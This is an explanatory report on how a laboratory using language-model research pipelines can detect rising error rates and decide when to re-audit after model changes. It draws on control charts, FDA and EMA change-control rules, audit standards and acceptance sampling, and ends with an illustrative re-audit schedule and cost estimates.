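Suppose an AI checker flags 5% of 750 claims as wrong. On another 50 claims, it flags three (6%), but experts find only one wrong (2%). The estimated error rate is 5% + (2% − 6%), or 1%. The correction uses new expert verdicts at every step, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the AI checker changes. The estimate is noisy with so few expert verdicts, so the method also adjusts how much weight it gives the checker's verdicts.

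### A changing mix and a short baseline

A p-chart or an ordinary CUSUM can signal just because users have started asking for different kinds of claim. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* describes the same problem in surgery, where a surgeon's results may get worse because the patients are sicker. Steiner and colleagues solved it with a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's preoperative risk.

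For a pipeline, the laboratory can give each claim an expected error rate and compare the week's errors with the sum of those rates. In the earlier example, where users began asking for more interpretation, the expected number of errors in 50 claims rises from 0.9 to 2.0. Two errors in a week, which would have been a bad result with the old mix of claims, would be normal with the new one.

The laboratory needs both charts, because the adjusted chart shows whether the pipeline has become worse at any given kind of work, while the unadjusted chart shows whether users are receiving more false claims, as they are in this example. The adjustment is only as accurate as the separate error rates, which are usually estimated from small samples.

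The baseline may be too short. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as a standard guideline. That may be enough for a measurement such as the diameter of a bolt, but at a 2% error rate there is a 13% chance that 100 claims contain no errors. The control limit calculated from them would then be zero, and the first wrong claim would trigger a signal.

Even with 300 claims, the laboratory's interval runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the true error rate could be 1% or 3%. If it has always been 3%, the chart with a limit of four errors will raise a false alarm about every 16 weeks. If it has always been 1%, false alarms will come about once in 12 years, but the chart will take more than a year on average to detect a doubling of the error rate.

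A self-starting chart needs no separate baseline period because it updates its estimate of the normal rate with each new observation. Chang and Ghafariasl credit the idea to Hawkins, who proposed such a CUSUM in 1987. The chart's weakness is that an increase soon after the start becomes part of the estimated normal rate.

### Early results with AI systems

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated decline in a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B. The model answered questions from standard benchmarks. From step 200, they gave it harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. The average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 280.

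With one true answer per step, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the alarm at about step 530. With 15 machine verdicts added per step, it did so at about step 500, or about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the verdicts. These alarms came between 250 and 330 steps after the questions changed, even though the experiments' default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A laboratory that allowed only a 5% chance would have to wait longer.

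*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM chart to monitor the share of cancers that a model detects, and reported that the chart quickly detected permanent drops. This too was a simulation, with 200 batches of 1,000 resampled cases each. At 50 claims a week, a research laboratory would need 20 weeks to fill one batch.

Other work monitors a model's data instead of its errors. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart that tracked how far new data differed from old in two sets of COVID-19 audio recordings. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sets out Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts for deployed models, but applies the Shewhart chart to a model's input features. Like the label-free tests, charts of the data cannot show whether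 errors have increased.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a method closer to an audit of research claims. An AI judge scores the output of a clinical system, clinicians check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, and a CUSUM chart tracks how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. If clinicians find more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same, the problem shows up only in the disagreement rate. A rise in disagreement could come from the judge, the clinical system or the mix of cases, so the paper recommends reviewing all three when the chart signals. It reports no results from a working system.

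### A pipeline that never settles

A more basic objection to using these charts on AI research is that they detect departures from a stable process, and a pipeline that gets a new model every few weeks never becomes stable. If a laboratory replaces its configuration every seven weeks and checks 50 claims a week, collecting a 300-claim baseline takes six weeks, which leaves only one week to use the chart. The laboratory also doesn't need a chart to detect the installation of a new model, because it already knows when that happens.

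The objection is valid for planned changes. Suppose an update doubles the error rate to 4%, and the laboratory calculates a new baseline from the first claims after the update. The chart's baseline will then be 4%, and its limit will rise from four errors a week to seven. For a planned change, the laboratory needs to compare the old and new versions directly.

But charts can still be useful between planned changes, because unannounced changes can occur at any time. Factories that make a few items of one kind and then switch to another have a similar problem. Chang and Ghafariasl describe short-run charts, which plot each measurement's difference from the target for that product, so that many short runs can share one chart. A laboratory could similarly plot the difference between each configuration's error count and the expected count.

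A simpler solution is to base the limits on what the laboratory can accept instead of what a particular version has achieved. A CUSUM needs only two error rates, which the laboratory can choose itself, for example 2% as acceptable and 4% as unacceptable. The laboratory can then reset the score to zero at each planned change and keep the same limits. It needs no new baseline, so an update that doubles the error rate cannot raise the limits.

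A chart can still miss a rise in the error rate because each configuration is replaced so soon. Suppose a configuration lasts seven weeks, with 50 claims a week, and the error rate doubles at the start of a random week. The p-chart has only about a 43% chance of signalling before the next replacement. If the rate instead jumps to 10%, which would be a serious failure, the chance is about 95%.

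## How regulated industries decide when a changed system must be retested

Control charts are mainly useful for unplanned changes. Makers of medicines and medical devices have dealt with planned changes for decades, including updates to the software that runs their factories. Before each change takes effect, they must decide which earlier test results are still valid and which tests to repeat. Financial auditors make a similar decision every year about their clients' accounting systems.

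### Keeping software in a validated state

Computer-system validation means producing documented evidence that a system is suitable for a stated use. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that the software's specifications match its users' needs and that the software can consistently meet its requirements. A manufacturer writes down what the software is for and what it must do, tests it against those requirements, and records the tests and any faults they reveal.

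Validation does not normally produce an error rate. A conventional program that calculates doses either follows its specification or has a defect, and it normally gives the same answer to the same input. FDA acknowledged that nobody can test software forever, so the aim is an acceptable level of confidence, which must be higher where a failure could do more harm. It also warned that testing alone is usually not enough, and recommended inspections and a controlled development process.

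Software is in a "validated state" while evidence shows that it remains fit for its use. Drapeau (2026), a consultant who advises drug manufacturers on AI, describes this in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* as a claim about continuity, because old test results apply only while the current system is close enough to the one that was tested. (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines.) Manufacturers protect the validated state through change control, a procedure in which, before a change takes effect, they record it and assess whether to retest.

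Under FDA's 2002 principles, the manufacturer must re-establish the software's validation status after any change, however small. The manufacturer first analyses how the change could affect the whole system, since a small local change can cause a large problem elsewhere. It then runs regression tests to check that the change has not harmed unaltered parts of the program.

Suppose an engineer changes how a factory program rounds temperatures. In its analysis, the manufacturer would trace every alarm, chart and report that uses a rounded temperature, then retest those. It could leave the staff training records alone because they don't use temperatures. Change control saves work only because someone can work out which parts of the system a change could affect.

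Nobody can yet draw such a line for a language model. Retraining can alter all of its parameters, and no one can list which answers depend on a given parameter. The ordinary updates in Sheng and Lu's study turned some correct answers into wrong ones on every benchmark, so everything the model can do counts as unchanged but vulnerable. Scaffold changes are sometimes closer to changes in ordinary software. A new tool for formatting references should affect only references, but Anthropic's experience with a prompt line about brevity shows how easily an engineer can misjudge what a change will affect.

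### How much testing a failure deserves

Retesting everything after every change would be expensive, and FDA now recommends matching the effort to the possible harm. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that device makers use in their factories and quality systems, including AI and machine learning tools, but not software inside the devices. The guidance replaced one section of the 2002 document and left the principle on changes in place. Its recommendations are not binding, but the law requires manufacturers to validate this kind of software.

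A software function has "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Something can be foreseeable without being likely, so a manufacturer has to consider a power cut even if it doesn't expect one. The guidance gives these examples, three of which come from systems that manage a company's materials and deliveries.

| What the software does | What a failure could cause | Process risk |
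|---|---|---|
| Orders materials and delivers them to production, where a qualified person checks them | The wrong materials arrive, and the person should reject them | Intermediate |
| Orders, delivers and checks the materials itself | The wrong materials go into the product | High |
| Delivers finished devices to users | A user receives the wrong device | High |
| Writes scripts for testing other software, in a separate test environment | Software updates are late | Low |

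The ordering and delivery work is the same in the first two rows, but the risk is high only where no person checks the materials. A manufacturer that stopped the human check would therefore need to reassess the software, even if its code and error rate stayed the same.

FDA gives no figures for how well the person checks. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 30% of rare targets. If the person checking missed the same share, and the software delivered the wrong materials 100 times in 100,000, 30 of those mistakes would reach production. If an update tripled the software's errors and the miss rate stayed the same, 90 would. A human check reduces the damage from a bad update, but the number of errors that get through still rises in proportion to the number the software makes.

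Companies also have to carry out the check. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to the manufacturer Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

For high-risk functions, FDA suggests that manufacturers consider scripted tests, which have written steps and expected results. For other functions, experienced staff may explore the software or try to guess where it will fail. Manufacturers should also use the risk to decide how often to repeat their checks.

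Monitoring after release can reduce the testing needed beforehand. The FDA reasons that a failure is less risky if the manufacturer can detect faults while the software is running. How much testing monitoring can replace depends on how quickly it detects faults. For example, a control chart that takes seven weeks to detect a doubling of the error rate would be a poor reason to skip a two-day test.

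The guidance also lets manufacturers use evidence from suppliers, and for some lower-risk functions the supplier's development and testing records may be enough. In one example, a company types oven temperatures into an ordinary spreadsheet, and may not need to test the spreadsheet beyond installing and configuring it. If the company adds its own formula to judge whether the oven is performing properly, it may have to validate that formula. If a manufacturer can't inspect its supplier, FDA suggests reviewing certifications and documents instead.

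A scientist might ask a research model to tidy a table, which carries little risk, and later that day ask it to decide which drug candidate to drop, which carries more. FDA's approach would require assessing each use separately, which is difficult when users keep inventing new ones.

### Periodic reviews and changes approved in advance

Change control covers only the changes that somebody notices and records. GAMP 5, a widely used industry guide to computer systems in drug and device companies, combines change control with periodic review. The owner of a system checks at planned intervals that the system still suits its use and that the records cover its changes.

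*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a consultant's case from a European drug company. The company had an AI tool that read reports of deviations, which are departures from normal production procedures, and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable on its own. In a periodic review, reviewers compared the company's sites and found that the tool had never rated any deviation from one site as high risk.

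The developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and, when it could not find them, rated deviations as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

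The team was unlikely to spot the pattern by reading one report at a time. If 10% of the site's deviations were high risk, even a perfect tool would give no high ratings in 59% of runs of five reports, but in only 1.5% of runs of 40. The software had not changed, so a procedure that called for retesting only after a version change would not have applied.

Frequent updates are a different problem because a regulator cannot review each one from the beginning. For medical devices that contain AI, FDA offers predetermined change control plans. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, describes these as FDA's most visible response to updates that can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. In a plan, the manufacturer describes a class of future changes, how it will test them, and their risks. If FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying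 again.

The protection a plan gives depends on the test it sets. Suppose that every three months a company retrains a device that detects skin cancer, and its plan allows the detection rate to fall by up to one percentage point from one version to the next. After five updates, the rate could be five points lower without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one FDA originally approved prevents these losses from adding up.

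Repeated testing can also let a harmful update through by chance. If the test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates, a company that tries ten of them over the life of the device has about a 40% chance of releasing at least one. The plan therefore needs a stricter test if the company expects to update often.

A manufacturer can write such a plan only for changes it controls or at least knows about. If the device sends its images to another company's model, and that company replaces the model without notice, nobody will run the test the plan requires.

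### Relying on last year's test

Financial auditors can skip some retesting when nothing has changed. Companies use internal controls to prevent or detect mistakes in their accounts. Some are fully automatic, such as a program that blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches an order. The US standard for auditing these controls in listed companies is *AS 2201*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees those companies' auditors. It lets an auditor conclude that an unchanged automated control still works without repeating the previous year's specific tests of it, as the consultancy Protiviti (2022) explains.

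The auditor can do this only if the company's general IT controls are effective. These controls cover, for example, who can change a program and how the company approves changes. According to Protiviti, auditors typically cannot use the shortcut in high-risk areas such as revenue.

Under the rule, auditors spend less effort testing the payment program and more testing whether anyone could have changed it. This makes sense for ordinary software, because an unchanged program will treat a mismatched invoice the same way this year as last year. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could collect similar evidence by comparing the model's files with a saved copy and checking who had access to them, but customers of a hosted model don't have the files.

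The international standard, ISA 330, adds a time limit. Auditors who rely on earlier evidence about an unchanged control must still test it at least once in every third audit. If the control has changed in a way that makes the earlier evidence less relevant, they must test it in the current audit. The time limit protects against unnoticed changes, but three annual audits could span many generations of language models.

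The PCAOB also requires auditors to test a control directly. They cannot infer that it works because they found no mistakes in the accounts. Similarly, a month without a complaint about a false citation does not show that a research pipeline's citation checker works. The model may have made no citation errors that month, or readers may have missed the errors it made.

Many companies pay an outside firm to process their payroll or transactions, and the audit rules for this situation are a closer match for a hosted model. The company's auditor can use a report from the outside firm's auditor, but the report counts as evidence that the firm's controls worked only if it includes tests of them, not just a description. The company's auditor can instead visit the firm to test its controls, or test the company's own checks on the firm's work, such as independently redoing a selection of transactions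 or comparing the firm's output with the original documents.

If a long time has passed since the period covered by the report, the auditor asks the company's managers what has changed at the outside firm. PCAOB lists some signs to ask about:

- announcements from the firm
- new staff dealing with the company
- changes in the reports or data it sends
- changes to the contract
- errors in its processing

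Only the announcements depend on the firm choosing to disclose a change. Customers need more evidence the longer it has been since the last tests, the more important the service is, and the larger any known changes are. A model provider could supply a similar report, in which an outside auditor tests how the provider controls changes to models, hidden prompts and serving software. Without such a report, customers can only redo some of the work themselves and look for signs of change in the output.

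### Draft Annex 22

Europe's proposed rules for AI in medicines manufacturing, *Annex 22*, combine several of these ideas. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted them with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

Under clause 10.1, a manufacturer must put a tested model, the system around it and the process it serves under change control before using the model. The manufacturer must then document any change to these and evaluate whether to retest the model. If it decides not to, it must fully justify that decision.

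The clause also covers changes to physical objects that the model uses as input. If a model inspects photographs of glass vials for cracks and the supplier switches to darker glass, the manufacturer has to consider a retest, even though the model and its software have not changed. FDA's 2002 rule, by contrast, applies when somebody changes the software.

Clause 10.2 requires effective measures to detect unauthorised changes, so a manufacturer cannot rely on everyone following the procedure. Clause 10.3 calls for regular monitoring of the model's performance, for example to notice that the lighting has deteriorated. Clause 10.4 adds monitoring of the inputs, to check whether they are still within the range the manufacturer tested.

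The two kinds of monitoring detect different problems. If a lamp in the vial inspection machine slowly dims, the model may start to miss cracks, and someone has to re-inspect some vials to find out how many. If darker vials arrive, a simple measurement of image brightness can reveal the change before anyone judges a vial. At the packaging site with no high-risk deviations, input monitoring could have shown on the first day that the reports came from an unfamiliar kind of work.

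To pass a test under the draft, a model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how good that process was. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes.

Even when the baseline is known, a manufacturer needs a large test to show that a model meets it. Suppose human inspectors misjudge 2% of vials. A model would have to judge 149 vials without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is no higher than 2%. A model with half the inspectors' error rate would pass this test only 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the manufacturer would need about 970 vials and could allow up to 12 mistakes.

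The draft also calls for enough test data to judge each relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. With four types, the manufacturer would need about 3,900 vials to test each as thoroughly. A factory can photograph that many vials quickly, but experts who need hours to check one research claim could not repeat a test of that size after every update.

PIC/S limits all these rules to static, deterministic models, which do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft therefore bars generative AI and language models from "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers could still use them for other work if qualified people were responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

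The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical uses within a robust, risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on the points raised.

EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect evidence on whether safeguards could make such uses acceptable. According to EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing the technology. The questions for experts included how safeguards could remain effective when the underlying model changes and how manufacturers could see changes made by cloud suppliers.

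EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry associations as leading all six topics on the open day. The associations' members know the factories well, but many also want to use the technology, so the presentations were unlikely to make the strongest case for keeping the ban.

Drapeau reports that EMA's inspectors aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. The Pharmaceutical Online article, dated 4 November 2026, still describes the annex as a consultation draft, so the exclusion could change.

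### Whether language models can fit these rules

The main argument for the exclusion is that the rules on change assume a known configuration. If a deterministic model gives even one new answer to a saved set of 100 inputs, something has changed. But suppose a language model gives different answers to 5% of the inputs each time the test is run again, and an update changes another 5%. The manufacturer would expect about 5 differences without the update and about 10 with it. If it investigated only at 10 or more, it would miss the update about half the time. More sensitive tests exist, but they cannot show whether the change matters.

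A deterministic model can still be unreliable. It may give the same wrong answer every time, or a different answer when somebody rephrases the question. Drapeau notes that drug companies already validate variable processes, such as potency tests that use living cells, by measuring how much the results vary and setting limits. He considers variable output a smaller problem than the combination of unknown training data, unreliable signs of confidence, unexplained answers and changes made by the supplier.

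His objection about training data concerns the draft's requirement to keep test data separate from the data used to build the model. A customer cannot prove that a model trained on much of the internet has never seen a similar document. This is a serious problem for old test sets, but the draft suggests a partial solution in collecting the test data after training has finished. Factory records from last month cannot have been in the training data of a model released last year. This works only if the customer can be sure that the model has not changed since its release, so it also depends on control over changes.

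The draft also suggests that models could flag a result as undecided when their confidence is low. Drapeau rightly objects that a language model can assign a high probability to a false statement, but low confidence can still be a useful warning, as it sometimes was in Sheng and Lu's study. A manufacturer would have to test whether low confidence predicts errors in its own use, and repeat that test after each update.

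In Drapeau's view, a manufacturer has little real control over changes it cannot observe when the supplier controls the model. For example, customers could not have recorded Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025 because they did not know about them. A contract could require notice of planned updates, but the supplier could not give notice of a bug it had not found.

The argument for allowing language models depends largely on human review. PIC/S already allows a manufacturer to test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer then has to monitor that person's training and consistency, and the person may have to review every output. Drapeau proposes building on this by approving each combination of person, system, version and task, and reassessing it whenever any of the four changes.

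He compares this to how drug companies test sterile production. Operators run the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine, so any microbes that get in will grow. The test covers both the room and the operators' technique, and a failure may come from either. The equivalent for AI would be to give reviewers realistic work under normal time pressure and see whether they catch fabricated references, altered facts and unsupported causal claims.

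Approving each combination of reviewer, system and task would reveal weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss, but it would create a lot of work. Five reviewers who each use one system for four tasks need 20 approvals. If the supplier releases a new version every three months, the company has to do 80 reassessments a year. Drapeau advises companies on qualifying their staff for AI, so he would benefit from wider use of the approach.

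FDA has proposed a less demanding approach for AI that companies use to support applications for new medicines. According to Drapeau, the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible for a particular use, so nobody has to declare the model valid in general. The company still has to define the use narrowly, which is easier for a tool that finds and summarises similar past deviations than for one that has to work out their cause.

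The arguments for exclusion are strongest for hosted models, which the supplier can replace overnight. They are weaker for an open-weight model that the manufacturer runs on its own computers, because the manufacturer can freeze its copy, detect changes to it, and test it on data collected after its training. The model's output might still vary, and it could still be wrong with high confidence, so it might not be suitable for every critical use. But the draft treats both kinds of model the same way.

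Safeguards for hosted models would need retesting too, because an automatic filter for false statements, like any other checker, may catch a smaller share of the next model's mistakes. EMA asked the workshop's experts what evidence would show that a safeguard keeps working through updates, and whether some critical decisions can't be made safe enough by any combination of safeguards and human oversight.

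## Designing a re-audit schedule for an AI research pipeline

Under Europe's draft Annex 22, a drug manufacturer would have to retest a changed model or justify not doing so. A research laboratory could follow the same rule, but it's easy to find reasons to skip a retest, so the laboratory should decide in advance how many claims to check after each kind of change. The schedule below is illustrative and untested. Its sample sizes follow from simple probability, but the classes of change are a matter of judgement.

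### A record for every claim

The laboratory stores each claim with its date and the configuration that produced it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial control systems, recommends fixing the model version and logging its identifier with every decision. The identifier may not be enough, since the same dated version of GPT-4o gave Liu opposite results a month apart. Regularly recording the model's token probabilities can reveal some changes that the version name doesn't show.

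The record should also show how the pipeline reached each claim, because other claims may depend on that one. According to *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), this history is buried in unstructured logs in current research agents. The paper proposes a protocol in which an agent records its hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief as explicit steps, and describes a trial on materials science tasks. If a laboratory with such a record finds that a melting point is wrong, it can look up which hypotheses the agent accepted because of that value.

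### Three classes of change

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update calls into question only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. How much to retest should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is, and how much the evaluation is supposed to prove. The schedule reduces this to three classes.

| Change | Example | What the laboratory checks | What a result with no errors rules out |
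|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A spelling correction in a prompt | Reference set only | Nothing about the overall rate |
| Tool | A new search index | Reference set and 60 fresh claims | A rate above 5% |
| Model or domain | A new model version, or a move from proteins to solar cells | Reference set and 300 fresh claims | A rate above 1% |

If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 60 correct claims in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 in a row would be 4.9%. Both chances are below 5%, so a sample of either size with no errors rules out the corresponding rate with 95% confidence. This assumes that the checker is reliable and that the claims come at random from many reports.

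The reference set also needs to be fairly large. If an update breaks 3% of the right answers, a set of 100 tasks will include at least one broken answer about 95% of the time. If the update breaks 1%, the set needs 300 tasks for the same chance. These tasks take less work to check than fresh claims because the laboratory already knows the answers.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar fixed set of core tasks and past failures, run automatically when the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or a large part of the document collection changes. The tests check for new factual errors and other broken requirements, and the wording of the output can vary. In the illustrative schedule, a new failure on the reference set moves a change up to the next class.

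The class of wording changes has to be narrow. A laboratory should treat a new instruction like a new tool, even a one-line instruction such as Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers.

Going back to an old model is also a change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether search results are relevant, and found that returning to the older version after a successful upgrade could break substantially more judgements than the upgrade had. The old audit still applies if the laboratory restores the exact configuration it audited, but not if engineers have since adapted the prompts to the newer model.

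### When errors do appear

If a pipeline's true error rate is 2%, a sample of 60 will be free of errors only 30% of the time. The table gives the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, after finding a given number of errors.

| Errors found | Upper limit from 60 claims | Upper limit from 300 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |
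| 6 | 18.8% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 24.8% | 5.2% |

(These limits are one-sided, so the figure for 6 errors in 300 is a little lower than the 4.3% at the top of the laboratory's original two-sided interval.)

An upper limit above 2% doesn't show that the error rate has risen. If the rate were still 2%, the laboratory would find 11 or more errors in 300 claims about 4% of the time, and 4 or more in 60 about 3% of the time. Counts that high are good evidence of a rise. With 9 errors in 300, the laboratory can't rule out a true rate of either 2% or 5%.

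It therefore has to decide what error rate it can accept. Suppose it chooses 5% and approves a new model if 300 claims contain no more than 8 errors, which is the highest count that rules out a rate above 5%. A pipeline with a true rate of 2% then passes 85% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% passes 15% of the time. The second pipeline is within the limit, but it usually fails because 300 claims are too few to show that.

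The same limit is harder to meet after a tool change, because a sample of 60 claims can rule out a 5% error rate only if all of them are right. A pipeline with a true error rate of 2% would fail this check 70% of the time. The laboratory could respond by checking another 240 claims and allowing up to 8 errors in all 300. This raises the probability of approving a pipeline with a true rate of 5% from just under 5% to about 7%. At a true rate of 2%, the laboratory would also have to check about 230 claims on average after a tool change, instead of 60. The smaller sample saves a lot of work only when errors are very rare. At a true rate of 0.2%, for example, 60 claims would be enough 89% of the time.

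### What to release in the meantime

Checking 300 claims takes weeks, and the laboratory has to decide what the pipeline may do in the meantime. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when the provider releases a new model version, the organisation should suspend any agent that uses it, discard the old baseline and reinstate the agent only after a new validation. Agents in the top two risk tiers get no exemptions.

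Research laboratories can often avoid stopping the pipeline by keeping the old configuration in use while the new one answers the same questions in parallel. Experts take their 300 claims from the new reports, which nobody relies on yet. This works only while the provider offers the old model. After that, the laboratory can pause the pipeline, or it can release reports marked as unaudited and hold back any claim that somebody is about to act on. Releasing unaudited reports in this way might be justified after a tool change. A wording change that passes the reference set needs no delay.

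*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a release check for companies whose software depends on a hosted model. The company first writes measurable rules for the model's behaviour, called "production contracts", and then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" sends an update for review if any group misses its threshold. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every JSON file correctly and produce no security violations. Because each group has its own threshold, better database code can't make up for a new security hole.

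Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models, running 25 prompts three to five times each through the web interface. Database and login functions stayed stable from model to model, but results for tasks with structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. They suggest the provider had made a silent change, but it could equally have been chance, because identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

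They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by intuition, that the prompts cover only failures they had thought of, and that nobody knows how many repeat runs are enough. Requiring "100% correct" also proves little with so few prompts. If a group has eight prompts and the model handles each correctly five times, its true failure rate could still be 7%, even if all 40 runs were independent. The trial shows that separate tests can reveal problems that an overall score would miss, but it used short programming tasks and did not measure an error rate for research claims.

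### Sampling between changes

After a configuration passes its re-audit, the laboratory still has to decide how many claims to check each week. Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling for this kind of decision. An inspector checks a random sample from each lot (a batch made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time) and accepts the lot if the sample contains few enough defects. Recent results determine how strict the next inspection will be.

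The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out these switching rules:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Inspectors reject 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Inspectors accept 5 lots in a row |
| Tightened | No acceptance until the supplier corrects the problem | Rejections under tightened inspection reach 5 |
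| Normal | Reduced | Inspectors accept 10 lots in a row with few defects in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced | Normal | Inspectors reject a lot, or production becomes irregular |

The department has since cancelled this standard, according to an editor's note under Yeung's *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size* (2004), but the international standards body ISO maintains similar rules. A supplier moves to reduced inspection when a running score of its results reaches 30 (SQC Online, *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*). The current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), applies to one producer using one production process, and inspectors must treat any other process separately. The supplier can be another department of the same organisation (Quality Magazine), so a laboratory could apply the rules to its own pipeline.

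For a pipeline, a lot could be one week's claims from one configuration. The following limits are illustrative.

| Inspection | Claims checked per week | Errors allowed | Chance of rejection at a 2% error rate | Chance of rejection at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 3 | 2% | 14% |
| Tightened | 50 | 2 | 8% | 32% |
| Reduced | 20 | 2 | 1% | 4% |

If a week fails inspection, the laboratory holds back the rest of that week's claims until someone has investigated the cause. Under the 1989 rules, inspection starts at the normal level, but a laboratory that has just installed a new model has good reason to start at the tightened level. It could move to the normal level after five good weeks.

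A laboratory that inspects weekly lots and replaces its model every seven weeks would never qualify for reduced inspection, because that requires ten good lots in a row and each new configuration restarts the count. The laboratory could reach ten sooner by using daily lots, but it would check the same total number of claims and so have no more evidence.

Skipping whole lots requires an even longer record. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) credits Harold Dodge with introducing the idea in 1955. Once inspectors have accepted enough lots in a row, they inspect only a random selection of later lots. ISO's rules for skipping lots, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), require a stable design, no change at the supplier that might harm quality and, unless the parties agree otherwise, six months of stable quality. A laboratory running a frozen open-weight model on a steady stream of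 similar questions might qualify.

Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated the risk of skipping inspections at ammunition factories. When quality was good and stable, there were no bad lots to miss, and the usual skipping method cut testing by up to 87%. When quality varied erratically from lot to lot, the same settings cut testing by 70%, but the share of bad lots accepted rose from 30% to 80%. Their own method, which gives old results less weight, did no better, because recent results were little help in predicting the next lot's quality. Skipping did much less harm when quality drifted gradually. An unannounced model change is more like erratic variation than gradual drift, so a laboratory that uses a hosted model shouldn't skip weeks in its audit schedule.

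ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) has other plans for series too short for switching rules. For a lot of 1,000 claims and a limit of 5%, the inspector checks 80 claims and accepts the lot if no more than one is wrong. A lot with 5% errors then has roughly a 10% chance of passing. But a lot with 2% errors would pass only about half the time, so this plan would hold up much of the laboratory's acceptable work.

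### Hours of checking and weeks of delay

If an expert needs two hours per claim, checking 300 claims takes 600 hours. Repeating the check for a new model every seven weeks takes about 86 hours a week, or roughly two full-time checkers. The total depends heavily on the two-hour assumption. In the test by Fan and colleagues, students took about five minutes per claim, which would reduce the total to 25 hours, but some claims in specialist reports take much longer than two hours.

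Two checkers would also finish each audit just as the next model arrived. Fifteen people could do the same work in a week, but few laboratories can find fifteen qualified experts every seven weeks. Checking a sample of 50 claims each week takes another 100 hours, so the whole schedule needs four to five full-time people.

Late detection also lets more wrong claims through. Suppose the pipeline produces 1,000 claims a week and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%, adding 20 wrong claims a week. A control chart takes about seven weeks to detect a rise of this size, and by then the laboratory has released about 140 extra wrong claims.

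These figures give a rough idea of whether a re-audit is worth the effort. Suppose one model update in four doubles the error rate, which is a guess. A re-audit before release, with the limit of 8 errors, would stop a bad update 85% of the time, preventing about 119 wrong claims on average. Over four updates, that averages 30 wrong claims prevented per re-audit, or one for every 20 hours of checking. Twenty hours is too long to spend preventing a wrong date in a background section, but it is worth spending to prevent a false lead that would take a chemist a month to follow. The re-audits would also block some good updates that failed by chance, and the laboratory would lose the benefit of those.

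A laboratory that can't spare 86 hours a week for re-audits can change models less often. If it changes them once every six months, re-audits take 23 hours a week. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* accepts that rapid model turnover sometimes makes a use impractical, but that doesn't make evidence about an earlier model apply to the current one.

### Looking back at released claims

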